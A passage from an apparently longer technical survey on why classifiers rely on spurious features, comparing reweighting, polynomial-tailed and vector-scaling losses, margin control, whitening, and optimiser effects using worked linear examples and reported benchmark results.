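| Limit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A majority animal on the wrong background gets the wrong label once this ratio exceeds 0.5. With equal weights, that happens at t ≈ 5, so reweighting solves the problem only if training stops early.

Discarding majority points can change the max-margin classifier, as Puli and colleagues point out, although a smaller training set is easier to overfit. In the version of the example where 5% of animals are hard to recognise, suppose all 10 exceptions are easy. Cutting the majority from 990 animals to a random 10 leaves only easy ones about 60% of the time, in which case the two groups are equally easy and the spurious weight is zero. Otherwise, at least one hard animal remains and the solution is still (0.4, 0.3).

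### Losses under which the weights keep their effect

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of reweighting to the exponential tail of the usual losses. They replace it with a polynomial tail, so that a point with a large margin z has a loss of roughly 1/z^α for some positive α. They prove that gradient descent then converges to the direction θ of length 1 that separates the data and minimises

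Σ aᵢ / (margin of point i under θ)^α

where aᵢ is the weight of point i. Unlike the max-margin direction, this one depends on the weights.

A point's weight has a lasting effect only if the point's gradient shrinks slowly enough as its margin z grows. Suppose the points are nearly orthogonal, so that each margin grows only through its own point's gradient. Under the exponential loss, a point with weight a reaches a margin of about ln(a·t) = ln a + ln t after training time t. The weight adds only the fixed amount ln a, which becomes negligible as the margin grows. Under the loss 1/z, the gradient is a/z² and the margin grows like the cube root of a·t, so the weight multiplies the margin by the cube root of a, and this effect doesn't fade.

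If one class has τ times as many points as the other, each point in the rare class needs a weight of τ³ for the two classes to contribute equally, because a point's total contribution grows only as the cube root of its weight. The usual weight, τ, increases that contribution only by a factor of τ^(1/3). For two classes of unequal size in very high dimensions, Wang and colleagues prove that with α = 1 and a weight between half and twice τ³, the test error tends to zero if the class centres are far enough apart. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 once the imbalance is large enough.

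Their theorem concerns unequal classes, not spurious features, but the formula for the limiting direction also applies to the example. Let r be the minority's total weight divided by the majority's, and let T be the cube root of r/2. For α = 1,

w_sp / w_core = (2 − T) / (1 + 2T)

Without reweighting, r is 1/9 and the ratio is 0.92, worse than the max-margin classifier's 0.75. With a polynomial-tailed loss, group sizes affect the limiting classifier, which is harmful unless the imbalance is corrected. Giving both groups equal total weight lowers the ratio to 0.47, just low enough for the classifier to label a majority animal correctly on either background. The ratio reaches zero at r = 16, when each exception counts 144 times as much as a majority point. Weighting each exception by the cube of the imbalance, 9³ = 729, would give a ratio of −0.18, so the best weight depends on the geometry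 as well as the group sizes.

Wang and colleagues tested the polynomial loss on neural networks trained past the point of fitting every training image. The networks classified cats and dogs, with ten cats for every dog, and hair colour in a small sample of CelebA, in which the rarest group had 33 photographs. Weights had little effect under the standard loss but improved accuracy under the polynomial loss, and raising them to a power above 1 helped further. With reweighting, the polynomial loss beat the standard loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. Combining early stopping with weights improved accuracy under both losses, and on CelebA it removed most of the difference between them.

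### Getting to the max-margin classifier sooner

If the max-margin classifier ignores the background but gradient descent is slow to reach it, faster convergence should help. Dividing each gradient by the current loss can speed up convergence by keeping the steps from shrinking as the loss falls.

On the four-point dataset with B = 1, p = 0.9 and the exponential loss, w_core then grows at a constant speed of 1. The spurious weight still levels off at 1.10, so the ratio of spurious to core weight after a training time s is about 1.10/s, compared with about 1.10/ln t for plain gradient descent. Reducing the ratio to 0.01 takes s ≈ 110, or about 1,100 steps of size 0.1, whereas plain gradient descent needs t ≈ 10⁴⁸. The rate of log t/√t that Axiotis and Sviridenko cite for growing step sizes lies between these two rates. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*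 (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) also reports much faster convergence in experiments with a normalised gradient.

The case for weight decay is weaker. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend it on the grounds that it speeds up convergence exponentially and reaches the max-margin solution in polynomial time, but they don't prove this. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² does make gradient descent settle quickly once it is near the minimum of the penalised loss. But that minimum isn't the max-margin classifier. On the four-point dataset, it satisfies

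M·e^M = 2p/λ for the majority margin M

m·e^m = 2(1 − p)/λ for the minority margin m

For p = 0.9 and a weight decay penalty of λ = 10⁻⁴, the ratio w_sp/w_core at the minimum is 0.14. Gradient descent without a penalty gets below 0.14 by t = 10⁴. Reducing λ to 10⁻⁸ brings the ratio to 0.07, and a ratio of 0.01 requires λ of around 10⁻⁵⁰, because the ratio falls only logarithmically in 1/λ, as it does in training time without a penalty. With a fixed step size, the time needed to converge is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so weight decay brings no real gain here.

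Faster convergence also doesn't remove a geometric skew. In the example, the classifier reaches a ratio of 0.75 sooner, and if the groups have equal weights, reweighting helps for a shorter period. With strong weight decay, reweighting keeps helping, because the minimum of a penalised loss depends on the points' weights. With equal group weights and λ = 1, the ratio in the example settles at 0.39, and the classifier still labels majority animals correctly on either background.

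### A different margin for each group

To remove the surplus margin that minority animals get from their shape, Nagarajan and colleagues propose multiplying the minority margins by a constant c below 1 before comparing them with the majority margins. The classifier then maximises the smallest margin after this scaling. Equivalently, it finds the smallest weights that give majority animals a margin of at least 1 and minority animals at least 1/c.

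In the example, both constraints hold with equality, which gives

w_core = (1 + 1/c)/5 and w_sp = 0.4 − 0.1/c

At c = 1, the solution is the ordinary one, (0.4, 0.3). At c = 1/4, it is (1, 0), and the classifier uses only the shape. Requiring four times the margin from animals that are four times as easy to classify makes the requirement equally hard to meet for both groups. The value 1/4 is also the example's κ, which measures its geometric skew.

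Nagarajan and colleagues require only a "sufficiently small constant", but c can be too small. At c = 1/8 the solution is (1.8, −0.4), so the classifier relies on the background in reverse. Overshooting is still less harmful here than doing nothing. A majority animal on the wrong background has a margin of 0.4/c − 0.6, which is positive for every c below 2/3, and the constraints ensure that animals on their usual backgrounds are classified correctly. The reversed weight causes errors only for animals whose shape is less clear than any in the training set.

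Gradient descent can reach this kind of solution if the loss treats the groups differently. The vector-scaling loss of Kini and colleagues gives each group g three adjustable numbers:

ω_g · log(1 + e^(ι_g) · e^(−Δ_g·margin))

The parameter ω_g is an ordinary weight, ι_g is an offset and Δ_g multiplies the margin. For a point with a large margin, e^(ι_g) multiplies the loss just as ω_g does, so neither ω_g nor ι_g changes the limiting direction. Δ_g does change it, because the points with the smallest values of Δ_g·margin supply nearly all of the gradient late in training, and the classifier therefore maximises the smallest of those values. Setting Δ to 1 for the majority and c for the minority gives the adjusted classifier above. Kini and colleagues prove this by minimising the loss under a bound on the norm and letting the bound go to infinity. They also prove a version for gradient descent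 in continuous time.

The same multiplier hurts the rare group at the start of training. When all outputs are zero, each point's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its Δ, so a small Δ acts like a small loss weight. In the example with c = 1/4, the ratio w_sp/w_core is 1.75 after the first step, compared with 1.23 under the ordinary loss. The ratio later falls towards zero, but only logarithmically, reaching 0.42 at t = 100 and 0.18 at t = 10⁴.

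This slow decline is a statistical skew, and a weight can remove it. If each exception also counts 36 times as much as a majority point, the two groups' gradients on w_sp cancel throughout training under the exponential loss, and the classifier never uses the background. The factor of 36 is the product of 9, which compensates for the difference in group size, and 4, which compensates for the smaller multiplier. The calculation supports Kini and colleagues' argument for combining the adjustments, since the multiplier corrects the classifier that training converges to, and the weight or offset corrects the classifier's behavior before it converges.

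Simulations by Kini and colleagues agree with the theory. In one, they trained linear classifiers on 100 points, with about 10% in the rarer class, and varied the number of features. Once there were enough features to separate the data, offsets gave the same average error across the two classes as an ordinary max-margin classifier, while multipliers gave a lower one. In another, from the paper's first draft, they applied group-specific margins to two groups, one of which made up 5% of the data. As the required margin for the small group grew, the difference in error between the groups shrank to zero and then reversed, because the large group's error had started to rise. The overall error was lowest with equal margins, so closing the gap raised it.

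Choosing the multiplier is difficult. Wang and colleagues tried the vector-scaling loss on their cats and dogs dataset with the published range of settings and got 58.6% accuracy. A wider search raised this by 10 percentage points, putting the vector-scaling loss 2 points ahead of their polynomial loss. On CelebA the two losses did about equally well. But when they combined each loss with a method that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, the polynomial loss was 8% better on the worst group.

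Group-specific margins are also less suitable when the classifier can easily memorise the exceptions, because it can then meet a higher requirement by memorising them more strongly. With 10 exceptions, 300 noise dimensions and B = 10, by the same rough estimate as before, the background's weight reaches zero when the minority's required margin is 16, and memorised noise supplies 15 of that. These noise weights would shift a new animal's margin by about 2.7 in either direction, while its shape contributes only 1. They would also disturb the majority's margins, which the estimate leaves out, so the exact figures are unreliable. Even so, a spurious weight of zero does not guarantee accurate predictions.

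### The same margin for every point

Puli and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which points are exceptions. It relies on their result that, in the noise model with fewer dimensions than training points (d < n), a classifier gives every training point the same positive margin only if it uses the core feature alone.

The theorem holds with probability 1. The difference between the core-only classifier and any other classifier with the same uniform margin must be zero on every training point. Since the points span all d dimensions, the difference itself is zero, so the two classifiers are identical. The training set also needs at least one exception, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. Without one, the background is a copy of the core feature, and any mixture of the two gives equal margins. For 1,000 points with 10% exceptions on average, the probability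 of drawing none is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

Ordinary losses keep falling as margins grow, so they do not favour equal margins. Puli and colleagues therefore use losses that are lowest at a finite margin, which they call margin control, and test four versions:

- **σ-damp** feeds the logistic loss with m·(1 − σ(m/T)) instead of the margin m, where σ is the logistic function and T sets the scale.
- **σ-stitch** uses the logistic loss up to a margin of u, then replaces m with 2u − m, so that the loss rises again.
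- **marg-log** adds a penalty of λ·log(1 + f²), where f is the classifier's output.
- **Spectral decoupling**, which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced for other reasons, adds a penalty of λ·f².

(The paper says that σ-damp is lowest at a margin of 0.278T. That is the largest value that goes into the logistic loss, and it occurs at a margin of 1.278T.)

σ-damp reached nearly 100% test accuracy on the 300-dimensional dataset where ordinary training stayed below 40%. Puli and colleagues then trained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of certain identities. They compared margin control with two methods that first train a model to identify likely exceptions. Just Train Twice then gives those points more weight in a second round of training, while Correct-n-Contrast trains a second model to represent them like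 other points with the same label.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group. The first number in each cell comes from choosing the training settings with group labels in the validation data, and the second from choosing them without group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
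| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| marg-log | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Without group labels, all four versions of margin control beat every alternative on all three datasets. With group labels, the two-stage methods do about as well as margin control on CelebA and CivilComments. Each figure averages only two runs, and the ordinary CelebA result has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so small differences mean little. The theorem also does not cover these networks. They have more weights than training points, so many different solutions give equal margins, and something other than the margins must determine which one training finds.

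Puli and colleagues also found that tuning the learning rate and weight decay changed ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. The best model came from a run with large values of both, and its loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. They suggest that the large values made training too unstable for margins to grow, which had much the same effect as margin control. The loss curves fit this explanation but cover only two settings.

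Equal margins favor the core feature only if that feature is equally strong in every animal. In the geometric-skew example, the weights (0.4, 0.3) give every training point a margin of 1, while the core-only weights (1, 0) give margins of 1 and 4. Because there are two kinds of point and two weights, only multiples of (0.4, 0.3) give equal margins. The σ-stitch loss with u = 1 would therefore lead to the classifier it is supposed to avoid.

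### Whitening

Whitening rescales the data before training so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. This removes the max-margin classifier's bias toward large-scale features. Holstege and colleagues studied the effect on linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on an existing neural network's features.

Whitening is closely related to margin control. For centred data, the squared norm of the weights in whitened coordinates is proportional to the average squared margin on the training points. The max-margin classifier on whitened data therefore solves

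minimise the average of mᵢ² subject to mᵢ ≥ 1 for every training point i

where mᵢ is the margin of point i. If some classifier can give every point a margin of exactly 1, this problem selects it. Holstege and colleagues also show that, on centred data, spectral decoupling in a linear model is the same as logistic regression on whitened data with a penalty on the norm.

In Puli and colleagues' noise model, whitening produces the core-only classifier when the core feature is perfect and there are fewer dimensions than training points, because no other classifier has equal margins. Holstege and colleagues also analyse the case where noise dimensions outnumber training points and both the core and the spurious feature have Gaussian noise of variance σ². The weights on those two features then approach the least-squares weights for predicting the label from them alone. For the values in their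 simulation, where σ is 0.1 and 90% of points belong to the majority, the predicted core weight is 0.97 and the predicted spurious contribution B·w_sp is 0.02. If σ were 1, these would be 0.40 and 0.24, so whitening doesn't remove the reliance on the spurious feature that comes from a noisy core feature.

The classifier still fits the training set by memorising some noise. From the limits in their theorem, the variance that this noise adds to a new point's output is

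σ²(1 + σ² − ρ²) / [((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)(ψ − 1)]

where ψ is the number of noise dimensions per training point and ρ = 2p − 1. At ψ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.1, which is harmless. At ψ = 1.01 it is about 1, as large as the signal. Whitening is therefore risky when the number of dimensions is close to the number of points, because it inflates directions in which the data hardly vary. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with a method that adjusts the estimated variances before rescaling.

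In the example with a geometric skew, whitening doesn't change the solution, whatever the value of p. The weights (0.4, 0.3) give every point a margin of 1, so both constraints remain active and the average squared margin has its lowest possible value of 1. The core-only classifier has an average squared margin of 0.9·1 + 0.1·16 = 2.5. In the simulations, the core feature has the same average strength in both groups, so ignoring the background makes the margins more equal, rather than less equal as it does here.

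Whitening can even increase reliance on the background. If B is 0.5 instead of 2, the background contributes only 0.2 of the ordinary max-margin classifier's margin, too little to cause errors. Whitening removes the difference in scale, which raises the background's contribution to 0.6 and gives a majority animal on the wrong background a margin of −0.2.

Whitening mostly helped on real features. Holstege and colleagues trained probes on networks they had already fine-tuned on each dataset, without using group labels. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which rescales each feature but leaves correlations in place. It also helped on CelebA. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the spurious feature. The difference there was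 not statistically significant.

As intended, the whitened probes relied on directions of much lower variance on all three datasets, but accuracy did not improve on MultiNLI. Whitening helps only if the spurious feature lies in a high-variance direction. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the negation words in MultiNLI may not lie in such a direction, and that the task may need them. They also acknowledge that whitening does not address the other causes of spurious reliance that Nagarajan and colleagues identified.

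## How far the linear account carries over to neural networks

The theory applies most directly to a linear probe, because the probe is a linear classifier on top of a frozen network. People usually fit probes with a penalty on the norm rather than by solving the max-margin problem, but Holstege and colleagues show that a fixed penalty creates the same preference for large-scale features.

The linear account can explain a probe's use of the background only if a linear classifier can separate the classes in the training set using the network's features. The core feature, the animal's shape, must also be linearly available, meaning that a weighted sum of those features can recover it.

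### What frozen features contain

A network that fits all its training images meets the first requirement, because its last layer is a linear classifier that separates them. Networks often fit the exceptions too. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks that did badly on minority groups at test time often had perfect training accuracy on those groups. But the lower layers may have memorised the exceptions, so separable features don't prove that the network can recognise every animal by its shape.

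Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the second requirement in *The Rich and the Simple*. They used Shah and colleagues' stacked digits and photographs, changed so that the photograph still always determined the label but the digit matched the label only 95% of the time. A network trained by stochastic gradient descent classified only 0.8% of its worst group correctly. Refitting the last layer on a validation set with equally sized groups raised this accuracy to 71%. Most of the failure was therefore in the last layer, which did not use information that the features contained.

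However, 71% is far from perfect. Even if a core feature determines the label in the pixels, it can be noisy in the features a network computes from them. The spurious feature then gives a probe additional information about the label, which is the older explanation for why classifiers use it. Holstege and colleagues say that methods that change only the last layer are remarkably effective but sometimes insufficient.

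### A margin theorem for whole networks

When all layers are trained, the closest counterpart to the theorem of Soudry and colleagues is in Lyu and Li's *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). A network is homogeneous if multiplying every weight by c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. A ReLU network with L layers and no intercepts has this property. A homogeneous network's normalised margin is its smallest training margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the list of all its weights.

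The theorem takes effect once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training point is correctly classified. From then on, under the exponential loss, the quantity

log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L

never decreases, and it gets ever closer to the normalised margin. Any direction that the weights approach is a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training point

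The proof splits the motion of the weights into changes in length and direction. Lyu and Li show that every change in direction raises the smoothed margin. Since the margin has an upper limit, the direction must eventually change very little relative to the growth in length, which is enough to establish the conditions for a stationary point. The proof covers ReLU networks only when training runs in continuous time, and it requires a smooth network for ordinary gradient descent.

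This is a weaker result than the linear one. Consider the worked example of geometric skew, where majority animals have core and spurious values (1, 2) and minority animals (4, −2). Replace each weight by a product of two, so that w_core = u₁v₁ and w_sp = u₂v₂. This is a two-layer network with one hidden unit per feature, and it can represent exactly the same classifiers as before. But the cheapest way to make a product w costs u² + v² = 2|w|, so the network's problem is now to minimise

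|w_core| + |w_sp|

On this dataset, the two-layer network still has weights (0.4, 0.3). But if the background's magnitude falls from 2 to 0.5, the original classifier has weights (0.8, 0.4) and the two-layer network has (1, 0), so only the original classifier uses the background. The result depends on the architecture as well as the number of layers. Lyu and Li cite a proof that fully connected linear networks of any depth still approach the ordinary max-margin direction.

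A stationary point also may not be the best solution. With the magnitude back at 2, a network with u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = 0 uses only shape. It satisfies the theorem's conditions, but its squared norm is 2, compared with 1.4 for the best solution. If both background weights start at exactly zero, they stay at zero, but small positive weights grow. For a linear model, every stationary point is the global optimum.

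The features also change during training. Lyu and Li show that the final weights solve a linear max-margin problem whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the end of training. In the shape-only solution above, the derivatives for u₂ and v₂ are zero, so the background is absent from the features. One can therefore calculate a geometric skew only after training, which is too late to predict what the network will learn.

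Training may also stop long before the limit. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a fixed learning rate, and after 10,000 epochs its normalised margin was about 0.00018 and still growing. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

### Suppression before the exceptions are fitted

A network can come to rely on a spurious feature before the margin theorem applies. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze an XOR example in which the label depends on whether two of the d input values (each ±1) are equal, and a third value agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of cases. They train both layers of a ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent, using fresh examples at every step.

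Their proof that minority accuracy tends to zero requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, along with small starting weights, a small learning rate η and large batches. It covers up to about (log d)/η training steps.

The spurious value correlates with the label by itself, so its weights start growing immediately. The network has to combine the two core values to use them, because neither correlates with the label alone. Both kinds of weight can grow exponentially at first, but the spurious weights have a head start larger by a factor of about √d. They soon give majority points a margin of about γ and minority points a margin of about −γ. Growth of the core weights then slows by a factor of roughly e^(−γ), because the majority points from which the network could learn the core rule already have a low loss.

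If λ stays fixed, γ stops growing at

ln((1 − λ)/λ)

where the two groups' pulls balance, as they do in the four-point dataset. The core weights then have a chance to catch up. In an idealised model with a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the core weight grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ). Starting from 0.01, it overtakes the spurious weight after about 13 units of training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) with 10% exceptions, 59 with 1% and 400 with 0.1%. Their simulations of full networks agree in outline. With enough exceptions, some hidden units learned the core rule while others kept the spurious feature.

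The network still gets the exceptions wrong, so margin maximisation doesn't cause this failure. Memorisation doesn't cause it either, because the data is designed so that no example appears twice. The core feature here is also harder to compute than the spurious one, unlike in the original puzzle.

Networks learn in a similar order on real images. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for land birds on land when given the whole image, only the bird, or only the background. The outputs for the background settled much sooner than those for the bird.

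### Large learning rates

In a linear model, the learning rate affects only how quickly gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction, as long as the rate is small enough. In neural networks, it can also affect which features the network learns. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of constant learning rates until the networks fitted all the training data. The exceptions made up 2.5% of the training set in the coloured-digit and paired-digit tasks, and 10% in several others.

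Higher learning rates improved accuracy on test sets where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. The effect also appeared in a Swin Transformer, a larger image network, trained on CelebA with a variant of Adam. In a ResNet18, raising the learning rate worked at least as well as changing the batch size, momentum or weight penalties. The paper's main plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

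Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large steps make the weights grow quickly while the network still relies on the spurious feature, so it makes very confident mistakes on the exceptions, and these come to dominate the loss. They prove that multiplying such a network's outputs by k makes the ratio of the exceptions' loss to the majority's grow like k·e^(αk) for some positive α.

The gradient matters more than the loss here, and the step size could affect it. Suppose a classifier uses only the background and gives majority points a margin of k and exceptions a margin of −k. Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the margin is e^k times as large for an exception as for a majority point. If 2.5% of points are exceptions, the two groups' total gradients balance at k = ln 39, or about 3.7. With very small steps, k rises to this value and stops, just as γ levels off in the XOR model.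 A large step can overshoot it, and at k = 6 the exceptions' total gradient is about ten times the majority's. A single exception's gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so most of this imbalance comes from the majority's gradient shrinking.

Measurements by Barsbey and colleagues fit the explanation. Test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from exceptions during training. They also estimated how much each pixel affected the output at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1. At the higher rate, the network's focus shifted from the spurious feature early in training to the core feature later. The correlation alone doesn't establish the cause, since a high learning rate could raise both quantities separately. The main runs ended when training accuracy reached 100%, which is about where Lyu and Li's theorem begins to apply, so they provide little evidence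 about margin maximisation either way.

### The optimiser's norm

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of the gradient's recent size, so its first step moves every weight by the same amount. On the four-point dataset with B = 1 and p = 0.51, the first step of gradient descent moves w_sp only 2% as far as w_core, but the first step of Adam, computed on the full dataset, moves them equally far.

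Adam can also have a different limit. For linear classifiers trained on the full dataset with a decaying learning rate, earlier work found that it minimises the largest absolute weight instead of the Euclidean norm. Both norms give the same solution on the four-point dataset with exceptions, where the spurious weight is zero, and in the geometric-skew example with B = 2, where the solution is (0.4, 0.3).

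The norms do lead to different weights when the four-point dataset has no exceptions. The table lists (w_core, w_sp) for a faint and a strong background, along with the margin of an animal after its background switches.

| Quantity minimised | Weights, B = 0.5 | Margin after switch | Weights, B = 2 | Margin after switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0.5) | −1 |
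| Euclidean norm | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| Largest absolute weight | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.33 | (0.33, 0.33) | −0.33 |

Minimising the largest weight makes the classifier use both features. This hurts when the background is faint and helps when it is strong, with the crossover at B = 1.

Experiments with neural networks show a similar reversal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, an optimiser that evens out its updates across the directions of each weight matrix, on MNIST digits with an added spurious pixel. SGD could do better than Muon or Adam when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better than SGD once the pixel was bright enough. The paper attributes this to the order in which networks learn features, so the agreement with the table doesn't confirm that the norm is responsible.

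Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam relied less on spurious features than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in all their comparisons. In one, a small coloured patch always agreed with the label in training and always disagreed at test time. A two-layer network classified 66.6% of the test images correctly when trained with SGD and 86% when trained with Adam. In the digit-and-photograph task, worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. After the last layer was refitted, it was 71% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam. Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

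Their theory attributes the difference to simplicity bias. They prove that, on data whose best boundary is nonlinear, gradient descent produces a linear boundary, while a simplified version of Adam produces a nonlinear one. The proof uses a loss that falls in direct proportion to the margin. Under that loss, a point's influence on the gradient does not shrink as its margin grows, so the points nearest the boundary never come to dominate training, and margin maximisation can't explain the result.

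It is also unclear which norm applies to Adam in practice. Adam usually adds a tiny constant to its divisor, and once the gradients are smaller than that constant, it behaves like gradient descent. In an MNIST experiment in *Flavors of Margin* (2024), that phase required a loss below 10⁻⁷, so a typical run would end before reaching it. Batch size can also affect the norm. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam approaches the ordinary max-margin classifier when it uses one example per step.

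Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, prove that the learning-rate schedule can also change which classifier Adam learns. They set the tiny constant in Adam's divisors to zero and let the rate vary as t^α in a homogeneous network with L layers. If α is below 1/L − 1, Adam is biased towards solutions whose largest weight is small. If α is above 1/L − 1/2, which includes a constant rate for any network deeper than two layers, gradients shrink faster than their running average decays, so the relative sizes of the divisors freeze at values from earlier training. Adam then acts like gradient descent with a different step size for each weight. It still maximises a margin, but the norm depends on the run, so the same dataset can lead to different classifiers from different starting weights.

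### Testing whether margin maximisation is responsible

Testing the linear account on a neural network would require a core feature that is no harder to learn than the spurious one. Training the same network on each feature alone would show how quickly it fits them. In the XOR and digit-and-photograph tasks, the core feature is harder to learn, so simplicity bias could explain the failures there.

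Researchers could also measure how a network's reliance on the background changes during training. They would switch the background of an image and record how much the output changes, first when the network has just fitted its last exception and then at intervals as the normalised margin grows. Any reliance at the first measurement developed before the margin theorem applied. If that reliance later fades while the margin keeps growing, a statistical skew is a better explanation than a geometric skew.

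Freezing the lower layers at the first measurement would separate the effect of the choice of classifier from the effect of further changes in the features. A max-margin classifier fitted to the frozen features should predict how the last layer behaves if it continues training alone. The fit should use new images with the same share of exceptions, because the network may have memorised the originals. If the new classifier does not use the background but the full network still does, the cause is probably memorised or changing features.

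Each comparison should keep the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and starting weights the same. A further run could change only the last layer's optimiser, to one that maximises the margin under a different norm. If the features are frozen, the linear theory predicts how this should change the weights, so the run could show that the margin explanation is wrong.

The experiment also needs a control network trained on balanced data made from the same images. Nagarajan and colleagues' balanced CIFAR-10 network was still sensitive to the coloured lines, so a network's reliance on the spurious feature is evidence for either skew only if it exceeds the control's.
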